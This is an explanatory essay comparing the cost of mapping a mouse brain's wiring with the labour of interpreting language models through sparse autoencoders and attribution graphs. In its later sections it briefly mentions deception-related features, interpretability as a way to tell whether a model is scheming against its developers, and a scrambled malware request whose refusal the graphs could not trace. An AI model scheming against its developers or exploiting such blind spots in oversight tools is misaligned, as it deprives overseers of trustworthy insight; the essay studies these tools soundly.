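A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fruit fly, and nobody has mapped them all. The most ambitious attempt so far covers about one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, the tissue that processes what the animal sees. In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said neuroscientists should not ask for the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons, because he thought it was impossible to get. The MICrONS consortium published a first draft of both for the mouse tissue in April 2025.

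The money came mainly from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies and hoped to find algorithms in the brain that would improve machine learning. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* (2016) reported that IARPA had set aside $100 million. That sum covered three teams with different methods, and only one, from Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton, made this map. The Allen Institute's contract was for $18.7 million, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several other funders also contributed. The $100 million is therefore a rough guide to the size of the programme, not the price of the map. Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* reports that the work took nine years and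 more than 150 researchers.

### Recording a mouse, then slicing it

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team recorded the mouse's neurons. They used a mouse bred so that its excitatory neurons glow when active. At Baylor, they held its head still under a microscope while it ran on a treadmill and watched videos, mostly ten-second clips from films, sports footage and computer-generated scenes. They recorded 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each, moving the microscope's focus between sessions to reach different neurons. In each session they also showed the same minute of video ten times to check whether the neurons responded reliably. Across all the sessions, they recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons.

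The Allen Institute then cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices over six months and produced two petabytes of images. At Princeton, software traced the cells and found 524 million synapses. In a hand-checked sample, 96% of the synapses it marked were real, and it found 89% of those present.

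Finally, the team had to match the glowing cells in the recordings to the same cells in the electron micrographs, using blood vessels as landmarks. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand, and software suggested matches for many more.

Fly researchers can usually map a brain without recording activity from the same animal. Most types of fly neuron have only a few members, which behave much the same in every fly, so a biologist can record a neuron in one fly and look up its wiring in another. In a mouse, a single type may include a huge number of neurons that respond to different things, so researchers can't infer what a neuron responds to from its type. They have to record its activity in the same animal they map.

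### 120,000 neurons, of which people have checked a few

Reports of the map give different numbers of neurons because some figures cover the whole block and others only part of it. The whole block contains about 200,000 cells, and GeekWire's *Reconstruction of brain cells* puts the number of neurons at 120,000. Bae and colleagues also give a figure of 84,035 for part of the block. During slicing, the team had to stop, trim the block again and change the knife. This left a break in the images, and the software traced the two sides separately. The larger side has about 65% of the slices, and the team has separated 84,035 neurons there from their neighbours. If neurons were spread evenly, that side would have about 78,000 of the 120,000, which is reasonably close. According to MICrONS Explorer's *Cortical mm3*, the project's data page, nobody has proofread any of the smaller side.

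Even on the larger side, most neurons have had little individual proofreading. By September 2024, people and software had made just over a million corrections, but only 1,433 of the 84,035 neurons (1.7%) had a proofread axon, and many of those axons were still incomplete. For the project's main study of activity and wiring, the team traced the full axons and dendrites of only 85 excitatory neurons.

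The map is still useful because the software makes far fewer mistakes on dendrites than on axons. In a sample of dendrites that proofreaders checked, the software had assigned 99% of the incoming synapses to the right cell. Proofreading one axon therefore reveals many connections. One fully proofread neuron has 1,412 outgoing synapses, and about three-quarters of them lead to an identifiable cell. The rest end on fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. For 365 of the synapses, the team had recorded the activity of the receiving neuron.

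### Neurons that respond alike

The project's best-known result concerns an old idea, that neurons with similar responses tend to connect. Earlier studies had found this in small pieces of the mouse's primary visual cortex. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also holds between layers of the cortex and between the primary visual cortex and neighbouring visual areas.

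The researchers began with 148 neurons that had proofread axons and recorded activity, and found 4,811 other recorded neurons that received synapses from them. For each pair, they calculated the correlation between the two neurons' responses to video, which is 1 if the responses rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. High correlations among connected neurons would not prove much by themselves, because neighbouring neurons often respond alike and their axons and dendrites are also more likely to come close to each other. The researchers therefore compared each neuron's partners with two other groups: "near misses", whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the axon but had no synapse with it, and neurons from the same region that the axon never came near.

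On average, connected neurons responded most alike, those that came close without connecting less so, and the remaining neurons least. This held within the primary visual cortex, within the neighbouring areas, and in both directions between them. An axon therefore tends to grow near neurons that respond like its own cell, and among the neurons it grows near, it tends to form synapses with the more similar ones.

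The choice is far from strict, though. Within the primary visual cortex, an axon formed about 1.12 synapses for every millimetre it ran close to another neuron's dendrites, so most close encounters came to nothing. Larger synapses, which are usually stronger, also tended to join neurons with more similar responses, but the correlation was only 0.032. Squaring that gives 0.001, which means that similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size. (The p-value printed with a plot of this relationship would fit a correlation of about 0.12, or 1.3% of the variation, so the two numbers may come from different analyses. The effect is very small either way.)

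Ding and colleagues also separated what a neuron responds to from where in the mouse's view it responds, using a "digital twin", an artificial network trained to predict each neuron's activity from the video. Similarity between two neurons in either respect made it more likely that one's axon would run close to the other's dendrite. Where an axon and dendrite did run close together, only similarity in what the neurons respond to made a synapse more likely.

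These results come from one mouse and a small group of proofread neurons. Incomplete axons probably make the effect look weaker than it is, because some pairs counted as near misses may have a synapse that nobody has found. The researchers also trained an artificial network with 1,000 units to classify images, and it developed a similar wiring pattern of about the same strength. Cutting connections between units that responded alike damaged its performance more than cutting equally strong connections chosen at random. This suggests the pattern might help a mouse see, but nobody has shown this by cutting such connections in a mouse.

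Biologists have gained a statistical rule about which neurons connect. The rule does not explain how a mouse recognises anything, and it is much less complete than their account of the fly's compass. The project's best tool for forecasting activity is a digital twin that does not use the wiring. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes this twin, which was trained on recordings of several mice. It can predict responses to kinds of video that were not in its training data, such as moving dots, but Ding and colleagues say they treat it as a black box.

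The benefit to machine learning is still mostly a hope. In 2016 the mathematician David Mumford, who was not part of the project, told Scientific American that he was more sceptical about transferring the findings to artificial networks than about the data. Nine years later, the director of the NIH BRAIN Initiative wrote in *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* that the work "will likely also inform AI models".

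### What a whole mouse brain would cost

A whole mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS block according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative, or about 1,000 times according to Princeton University. The standard estimate of the cost of mapping it comes from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the report's main figures. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, and the images would fill about 500 petabytes. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

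Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adds a step from the same report. Aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer would cost $400 million a year for two years. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops cheaper mapping methods, says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total. That is about right at the top of Wellcome's range, where proofreading is $21 billion out of roughly $22 billion. At the bottom of the range, it is $7 billion out of $8 billion, or about 88%. (Payne also gives a figure of $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which comes to $14–30 billion and doesn't match the total he quotes.)

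Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the work would take about 100,000 person-years with today's technology. Dividing the cost by that figure gives $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, so the cost is essentially wages.

Proofreading takes so much labour because axons are thin, branched and sometimes very long. The longest excitatory axon that the MICrONS team traced ran for 18.9 millimetres inside a block little more than a millimetre across. A fold in one slice or a faint membrane can make the software lose the fibre or join it to a neighbour. If the software made one mistake every tenth of a millimetre, a 19-millimetre axon would need about 190 corrections, and each one missed near the cell body could cut off hundreds of synapses or assign them to the wrong neuron. Faster microscopes produce more images to proofread without making the proofreading faster.

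Bae and colleagues report that each axon the MICrONS team proofread needed between 100 and 1,000 edits, and that a full-time proofreader could make 400 to 600 a week. At 500 a week, one axon takes between a day and two weeks. Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years for 70 million neurons works out to just under three hours each. Many neurons elsewhere in the brain are smaller and simpler than the ones the MICrONS team chose, which may account for part of the difference, but the estimate still looks optimistic for that team's methods. The latest fly map needed only about half an hour per neuron.

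### Three techniques behind the $100 million claim

Some researchers now expect a much lower price. Asimov Press' essay claims that recent advances could make it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Payne predicted in December 2024 that E11 Bio's methods could make a map 100 times cheaper within five years, which would cut Wellcome's proofreading bill to $70–210 million. Both forecasts depend on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and automated proofreading.

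Expansion microscopy uses a swelling polymer to enlarge brain tissue by up to 20 times, so that a cheaper microscope can photograph it. An ordinary light microscope can't separate two fibres 20 nanometres apart, but it can once a twentyfold expansion has moved them 400 nanometres apart. Laboratories already use this on small pieces of tissue. Payne expects imaging to cost a tenth as much as with electron microscopes, at similar speed and resolution. A light microscope can also pick out stained molecules such as ion channels, which electron micrographs mostly do not show. Seeing these molecules could matter as much as the lower price to anyone who wants to simulate the map.

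Protein barcodes help the software recognise a neuron after losing track of it. E11 Bio uses genetic methods to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 protein tags, which researchers then stain one after another. Each tag is either present or absent, so there are

2¹⁸ = 262,144

possible combinations. If an axon disappears at a damaged slice and several fibres emerge on the other side, the software can pick the one with the same tags. Two neighbouring neurons will rarely match by chance. In a whole mouse brain, however, about 270 neurons would share each combination, and long axons would bring some of them together. Giving every neuron its own code would take at least 27 tags, and more in practice, because the combinations are random.

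E11 Bio has demonstrated the method only in a pilot study of part of a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Payne hoped to increase both the number of combinations and the volume of tissue about tenfold each year, but acknowledged that much work remained before the method could handle large volumes. The 100-fold saving is E11 Bio's projection for its own technology.

Automated proofreading has the most direct evidence, though much of that evidence comes from flies. *Autoproof* (2025) trained software on human corrections and tested it on the map of the male fly. The software could deliver 90% of the value of the usual proofreading at 80% lower cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years, but this raised the share of connections with a known neuron at both ends by only 1.3 percentage points. The MICrONS team also used software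 for more than 164,000 of its corrections.

An 80% saving would still leave a proofreading bill of $1.4–4.2 billion for a mouse. Asimov Press gives more emphasis to PATHFINDER, a Google Research tool that can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a cubic millimetre (a billion cubic micrometres) would take about 14,900 hours, and the 500 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain would take 7.4 million. If these are hours of human work with the tool, a mouse brain needs about 3,700 person-years instead of 100,000. Even at $70,000 a year, that would cost roughly $260 million, more than twice the budget for the whole project. If they are computer hours, the cost could be far lower, provided the results need little checking.

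Even with Payne's other savings, a $100 million project would have little money left for human proofreading. Cutting the cost of imaging to a tenth would bring it to about $30 million. He expects computer tracing to become 10 to 100 times cheaper, which would bring it to $8–80 million. In the best case, about $62 million would be left for proofreading, or 89 cents per neuron, enough to pay one person for about a minute and a half at $35 an hour. The $100 million map therefore needs software that gets nearly every neuron right without human help, which nobody has shown on a whole mammalian brain.

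Other assessments are more cautious. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, say only that the mouse brain "might be within reach in the near future". Wellcome recommends a goal of 10 to 15 years and has since funded work toward it through *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (2024). The NIH expects its own programme, CONNECTS, to take many years.

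### From $16,500 to $1.40 per neuron

The price per neuron shows how large the promised drop is. At roughly $100 each, the price that *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* gives for larval zebrafish, 70 million mouse neurons would cost $7 billion. A $100 million map would have to cost

$100,000,000 ÷ 70,000,000 ≈ $1.43 per neuron

| Map | Neurons | Cost per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
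| Worm, original map | 302 | $16,500 | about $5 million |
| Mouse, at the zebrafish price | 70 million | $100 | $7 billion |
| Mouse, Wellcome's imaging and proofreading | 70 million | about $103–304 | $7.2–21.3 billion |
| Mouse, the five-year claim | 70 million | $1.43 | $100 million |

The price per neuron fell 165-fold between the worm and the zebrafish, over about four decades. It would have to fall another 70-fold in about five years. That could happen, since most of the earlier fall came from replacing people with software, and the new methods would replace more of them. But price per neuron is a crude measure, because a neuron in a fish a few millimetres long has much less axon to trace than one that crosses a mouse's brain. Mapping a mouse brain at the zebrafish's price per neuron would therefore already be an improvement. The close match between the zebrafish price and the bottom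 of Wellcome's range is partly luck.

Some of the lowest figures also leave out start-up costs. Payne cites estimates that later mouse maps could cost tens of millions of dollars each, or perhaps $10 million, after someone has paid to develop the methods and buy the microscopes. The worm's $5 million and the fly's person-years also exclude start-up costs.

### The argument for a map with no question attached

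Larry Abbott and colleagues made the case for mapping a whole mouse brain in *The Mind of a Mouse* (2020). Payne cites their article for the hope that such a map would help researchers simulate brain circuits and learn how the brain stores individual memories. Supporters often compare the project with the Human Genome Project, which gave biologists a reference they could all use. Sebastian Seung, who helped lead MICrONS, told Princeton that a few keystrokes could now find information that "would have taken a whole Ph.D. thesis to get before". Sharing the map spreads its cost over many studies, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The worm's map is a good precedent, as other papers have cited it thousands of times.

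A map can also reveal things that nobody knew to look for. Bae and colleagues point out that biologists had described only about 20% of the neuron types in the fly's central brain before mapping revealed the rest.

The common objection is that this work is expensive and starts without a question. Jeff Lichtman, whose laboratory worked with another of the MICrONS teams, cheerfully accepted that description in 2016. "There's no idea," he told Scientific American. He said the brain is complicated and nobody had really seen it before, "so let's take a look. What's the risk in that?"

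The main risk is that the money could have paid for something else. At $10 billion, a mouse map would compete with other neuroscience research, and its supporters would need to show that it would teach biologists more than thousands of smaller projects. At $100 million, it would cost about as much as the whole MICrONS programme, and Lichtman's answer would be much more convincing. People who disagree about whether to build the map may therefore disagree about how far proofreading software can lower its cost.

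Even in MICrONS, though, the researchers had to choose questions. They showed the mouse videos instead of, say, teaching it a task, so the recordings are of little use for studying how it makes decisions. They also had to choose which axons to proofread first, and Ding and colleagues chose those of neurons that responded well to the videos and were likely to connect different visual areas. The NIH now funds a service that lets outside researchers request proofreading for their own questions. This is sensible when labour is scarce, but it also means that the finished part of the map reflects what people already wanted to know.

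Even after one complete map, the spending would continue. Wellcome says that getting the most from that map would require maps of many smaller pieces of mouse brain, combined with recordings of activity or labels for molecules. Andreas Tolias, another leader of MICrONS, gave Princeton a reason: "The connectome is not necessarily the neural code."

### Simulating a brain without a map

The Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013, set out to simulate the human brain without first mapping all its connections. Its founder, Henry Markram, wanted a working computer model within ten years. No one had a connectome of a human brain or of any other mammal's, so the modellers would have had to infer most of the connections from samples and general rules. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management, and it turned toward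 brain atlases, software and computing services. It had spent about €600 million when it ended in 2023, far less than the $2 billion investment Scientific American had described in 2016. The project produced detailed atlases and a shared research platform, but it did not simulate a human brain.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Asimov Press, the model took 120 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity, and ran for about five simulated minutes. But its wiring was an informed guess based on an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. The team also limited each neuron to an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

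The failure of the Human Brain Project's bottom-up approach is weak evidence about the value of maps, because the project never had one. Its modellers had to guess both the wiring and the properties of the neurons, whereas Shiu and colleagues started from the fly's actual wiring.

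## Language models: what bottom-up mapping costs when the wiring is free

Researchers who have a language model's weights already know its wiring. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* concludes that complexity, rather than opacity, makes such networks hard to understand. Mapping them has still been slow, because the weights connect individual units, and units are usually the wrong parts to map.

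### More features than units

In the fly's compass, each neuron stands for roughly one heading, so biologists could treat individual neurons as the circuit's parts. But a unit in a language model typically responds to several unrelated things, like the image-classifier unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, with many directions sharing the same units.

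A network with two units and three features shows how this can work. Suppose the features are French text, sport and computer code, and that activations can be negative. The features have these directions:

French = (1, 0), sport = (−0.5, 0.87), code = (−0.5, −0.87)

French text at strength 2 sets the two units to 2 and 0. Sport at strength 2 sets them to −1 and about 1.7, and code sets them to −1 and about −1.7. The first unit responds to all three features, so it has no single meaning. Anyone who knows the three directions can still tell which feature is present.

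Sharing units becomes a problem when several features are active together. French and sport, each at strength 2, set the units to 1 and 1.7. A fourth feature halfway between them would produce the same values. A real model has far more units, so it has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other and interfere only slightly.

The file of weights doesn't list these directions, so a bottom-up researcher has to find the parts of the network before she can trace the connections between them. Biologists can find the parts of a brain with little effort from the outlines of cells.

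### Circuits traced by hand

Early circuit researchers avoided this problem by studying units or larger components that seemed to have a clear role. In image classifiers, they found units that detect curves and followed the weights to later units that combine curves into more complicated shapes.

In 2022 researchers traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom were in the kitchen when Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is the indirect object, Anna. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, calls this a very complex circuit for a simple behaviour. The circuit includes more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. It leaves out the model's MLP layers, which are made of ordinary units and process information between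 attention layers.

A year later, Google DeepMind tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to learn how it picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question. AI Frontiers reports that after months of intensive work, the team found a group of components that seemed to be involved. Those components did worse when the team slightly changed the format of the task, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

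### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers first run the model on a great deal of text and save the activations at one point inside it. For each set of activations x, the autoencoder calculates how strongly each feature i in its dictionary is present:

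fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and bᵢ is a constant. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, each scaled by its strength:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where c is another constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following total as small as possible:

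(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first part penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily. Without the second part, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly using thousands of meaningless features at once.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions from the two-unit network and uses them as both e and d, with the constants at zero. French text at strength 2 gives x = (2, 0). The three features score 2, −1 and −1, and the negative scores become zero, which leaves French at strength 2, the correct result. If French and sport are both present at strength 2, they score 1 each, and code's negative score becomes zero. The right features are active but at half their true strength, so the autoencoder's copy of the activations is wrong. A dictionary can therefore contain sensible features and still lose much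 of what the model was doing.

### What 34 million features covered

Anthropic first used this method on a model with a single layer. It then moved to its own commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, a step it described as scaling up by many orders of magnitude. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

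The features have no names when training ends, so people or other language models look at the text that activates each one and guess what it stands for. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Turning features up or down changed the model's output in ways that fitted their labels.

Some labels are less reliable. AI Frontiers cites a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which the sentences that most strongly activated a unit formed a convincing pattern. In a different set of text, other kinds of sentences activated it most.

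The dictionaries were far from complete. For a given word, fewer than 300 features were active on average, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest dictionary was therefore 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features, roughly 11.7 million compared with 1 million.

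Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts tend to need a larger dictionary before they get a feature of their own. The compute needed to train a dictionary is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. The best results require increasing both, and doubling both quadruples the compute. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can't compare the compute used for the dictionary with the compute used for the model.

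A dictionary for one layer is also only a list of parts. It doesn't show what activates a feature or how the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, but warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things.

### From features to a graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a way to connect the parts. They used a transcoder instead of a sparse autoencoder. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for a step of the calculation, whereas an autoencoder only describes the activations at one point. Each feature in their version can also feed into all the later layers, so one feature can take the place of a chain of near-copies.

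They then replaced the model's MLP layers with transcoder features. This "replacement model" is not very accurate by itself. The best version for a small 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next word on half the prompts in a test that left out the easiest ones. For each prompt they studied, the researchers therefore added whatever the features missed as "error nodes". They also made the attention layers, which move information between words, behave as they had in the original. With these corrections the output matches exactly, though the replacement may still reach it in a different way.

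The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs. An arrow's strength is the first feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the second, and the strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

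A graph with invented numbers shows how to tell. Suppose a "Dallas" feature is active at 4 and a "capital" feature at 3. "Dallas" connects to "Texas" with weight 0.5, and "capital" connects to "say a capital" with weight 1. Three features connect to "say Austin": "Texas" with weight 1, "say a capital" with weight 0.5, and "Dallas" directly with weight 0.25. An error node adds another 0.5. Then

"Texas" = 4 × 0.5 = 2

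"say a capital" = 3 × 1 = 3

"say Austin" = (2 × 1) + (3 × 0.5) + (4 × 0.25) + 0.5 = 5

The route through Texas supplies 2 of the 5 units, or 40%. The capital route supplies 30%, the direct shortcut 20%, and 10% comes from an unknown source. According to the graph, switching "Dallas" off should reduce "Texas" to 0 and "say Austin" to 2, and leave "say a capital" at 3.

The real graph contained both the two-step route and a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph in the original model by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" group largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust the groups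 to fit the results.

### The price of a graph

The transcoder has to be trained only once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the training time for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, whose weights are public. A transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours to train on an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the first would cost about $630 and the second about $11,500, or less than a quarter of a cent per feature for the second.

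That is much less than $1.43 per neuron, the hoped-for price of a mouse map. But the estimates cover a single training run, not staff or failed attempts, and the cost rises quickly with size. The larger run needs 18 times as much computation for a model 4.5 times as big.

Most of the effort comes afterwards, when people read the graphs. The software first prunes each graph by removing the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. This typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. More pruning makes the graph easier to read but less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58.

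Anthropic says understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every prompt took three hours, researchers would spend about 12 hours for each satisfying account, or less if they abandoned unpromising graphs early. Even the successful accounts covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

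Each graph explains one output token for one prompt. Reading a graph for every word of a 1,000-word answer would take 3,000 hours at the same rate, or a year and a half of full-time work. Researchers could skip many of those words, but if they were checking for something hidden, they wouldn't always know which ones. As with proofreading a mouse's axons, the work is mostly skilled labour and grows with the amount of material. When Anthropic released its graph-making tools for public models in May 2025, it included graphs that its own researchers had not yet analysed.

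A new model also needs a new dictionary and new graphs. This would matter less if different models contained similar circuits, an idea that *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls the universality hypothesis. The hypothesis has some support. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Tigges and others showing that the findings of many circuit studies stay consistent as a model trains and across model sizes.

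### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs also failed to fully explain how a model answers multiple-choice questions, a problem the Chinchilla team had spent months studying. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865, the model chose B. The graph showed that it said "B" because of a feature that responds to the text after "(b)", but not how the model knew that 1945 was right.

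This is because the researchers had fixed the attention layers. Their graphs show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it, and in this example the interesting part was how the model chose what to move. With further work by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found features that seem to mark the correct answer, but they describe their account of the rest as largely conjecture. They found many other prompts for which fixed attention made the graphs "essentially useless".

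Error nodes cause a different kind of failure. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. The team could not trace what led to the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. This limits the method's usefulness for safety, since people who attack a model often use text unlike ordinary training data.

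The graphs also show only active features, although a model's behaviour may depend on a feature that something else has turned off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer" that familiar names suppress. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to pick these features out from tens of millions of other inactive ones. The team found these features by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. That works only if the researcher already suspects what kind of comparison will help.

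### An attempt at a connectome

An attribution graph is more like a recording of the route one signal took than a connectome. A list of the connections between features that hold for every prompt would be closer to a connectome. Ameisen and colleagues calculated such connections from the transcoder's weights and wrote that this lets them estimate a "connectome" of the replacement model.

Most of the wiring was hard to understand. All the features write to and read from the same shared set of activations, so nearly every feature has some connection to every other. Many strong connections join features that are never active together, so they never affect the model's behaviour. The team calls this interference. The worm's nerve ring was hard to interpret for a similar reason, since its many cross-connections ruled out very few routes, but those connections were at least physical contacts between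 cells.

One remedy is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together. For a feature that prompts the model to name a game, this removed many connections to unrelated features and kept sensible ones, such as the connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But it also hides inhibition, because if one feature always silences another, the two are never active together and the method discards the inhibitory connection.

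The connectome was much clearer when the team restricted it to features involved in adding two-digit numbers, and most of the connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed into features for a number ending in 5. This small success suggests that researchers may be able to read parts of a complete map once they know which parts they need.

### Simpler models and automated analysis

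Researchers can reduce the labour by training a model to be easier to read, as Gao and colleagues did with their weight-sparse models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that half a dozen attention channels and units in such a model can explain a behaviour about as complex as the indirect-object task. The GPT-2 circuit had over 1,500 channels, more than 200 times as many. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because only the new models were built to be readable.

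Such models take a lot of compute to train and run, though, and explaining them doesn't explain the models people use. The essay suggests building "bridges" that tie a sparse model to an existing one on a narrow range of text, or making only part of a network sparse. Another possibility is to split the weights into simpler components, which Ameisen and colleagues say has shown initial success in small-scale settings.

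Software can already do some of the searching. One method switches components off one after another and keeps those that affect a chosen task. It has to run the model again at every step, so later versions estimate the effects from gradients, which show how a small change in each component would alter the output. Both approaches produce a list of important components, but people still have to work out what each one does.

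Language models can help with that as well. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to score, from 0 to 3, how well a proposed description of a feature matched the text that activated it. In later work on graphs, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but found human ones generally more reliable. They also tried to automate grouping related features but found no method good enough to replace doing it by hand. Labeling and grouping were the slow parts of the work in early 2025.

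### DeepMind changes course

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. According to AI Frontiers, they said their results had been disappointing. In their tests, a simple baseline detected harmful intent in users' messages better than autoencoders did, which is a serious problem for a method that takes far more compute than a probe.

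This test shows that autoencoders make poor detectors, at least for that task. Someone with labelled examples of what she is looking for can train a classifier directly on the activations and use all the information in them, whereas an autoencoder discards some of it before the classifier runs. The better argument for autoencoders is that they may reveal something nobody thought to label, which a detection test doesn't measure.

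AI Frontiers concludes more broadly that interpretability research has produced roughly no returns, and it gives a reason to expect this. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain what they do, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model that does the same thing. Any short explanation must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a good argument against a short explanation of an entire model, but a weaker one against an explanation of one behaviour, such as naming the capital of Texas. The article's author works on representation engineering, the main competing approach, and does not discuss the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published two months earlier.

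*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Its author thinks a model's behaviour may not be enough to distinguish between rival explanations, for instance to tell whether the model is scheming against its developers. The essay compares relying on behaviour to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time, when a debugger would show at once that the programmer's assumptions were wrong. The author also expects understanding to remain useful as AI systems change, while many less laborious methods stop working.

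One demanding way to test a written explanation of a feature is to use it to simulate when the feature should be active, put the simulated values into the model and check whether the model still performs well. According to the essay, every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests of this kind that the field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. The author considers this healthy because it leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but a sceptic could reasonably see the zero as evidence that full understanding is out of reach.

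One commenter on the essay takes roughly that view. A model that has learned about the world contains much of the world's detail, so no person could hold a full explanation of it in mind. Looking up only the relevant part wouldn't be enough for certainty, because the researcher would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. When someone removes a component, the rest of the model can also partly compensate, which makes experiments harder to interpret. The commenter still wants people to pursue this research as part of a wider portfolio, so the disagreement is more about the goal than about whether to fund the work.

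### How far the graphs guide, predict and explain

Attribution graphs have already led to some surprises when used to guide experiments. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing those features, or adding one for another word, changed how the second line ended. The team found such planning in about half the poems it examined. This contradicted the researchers' expectation that the model would improvise and choose a rhyme when it reached the last word. Biologists studying the fly's compass, by contrast, had known what to look for.

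The graphs make fairly good predictions over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. The tests in the individual case studies were easier to pass, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only whether the effects went in the right direction, and chose the layers where the effect was largest.

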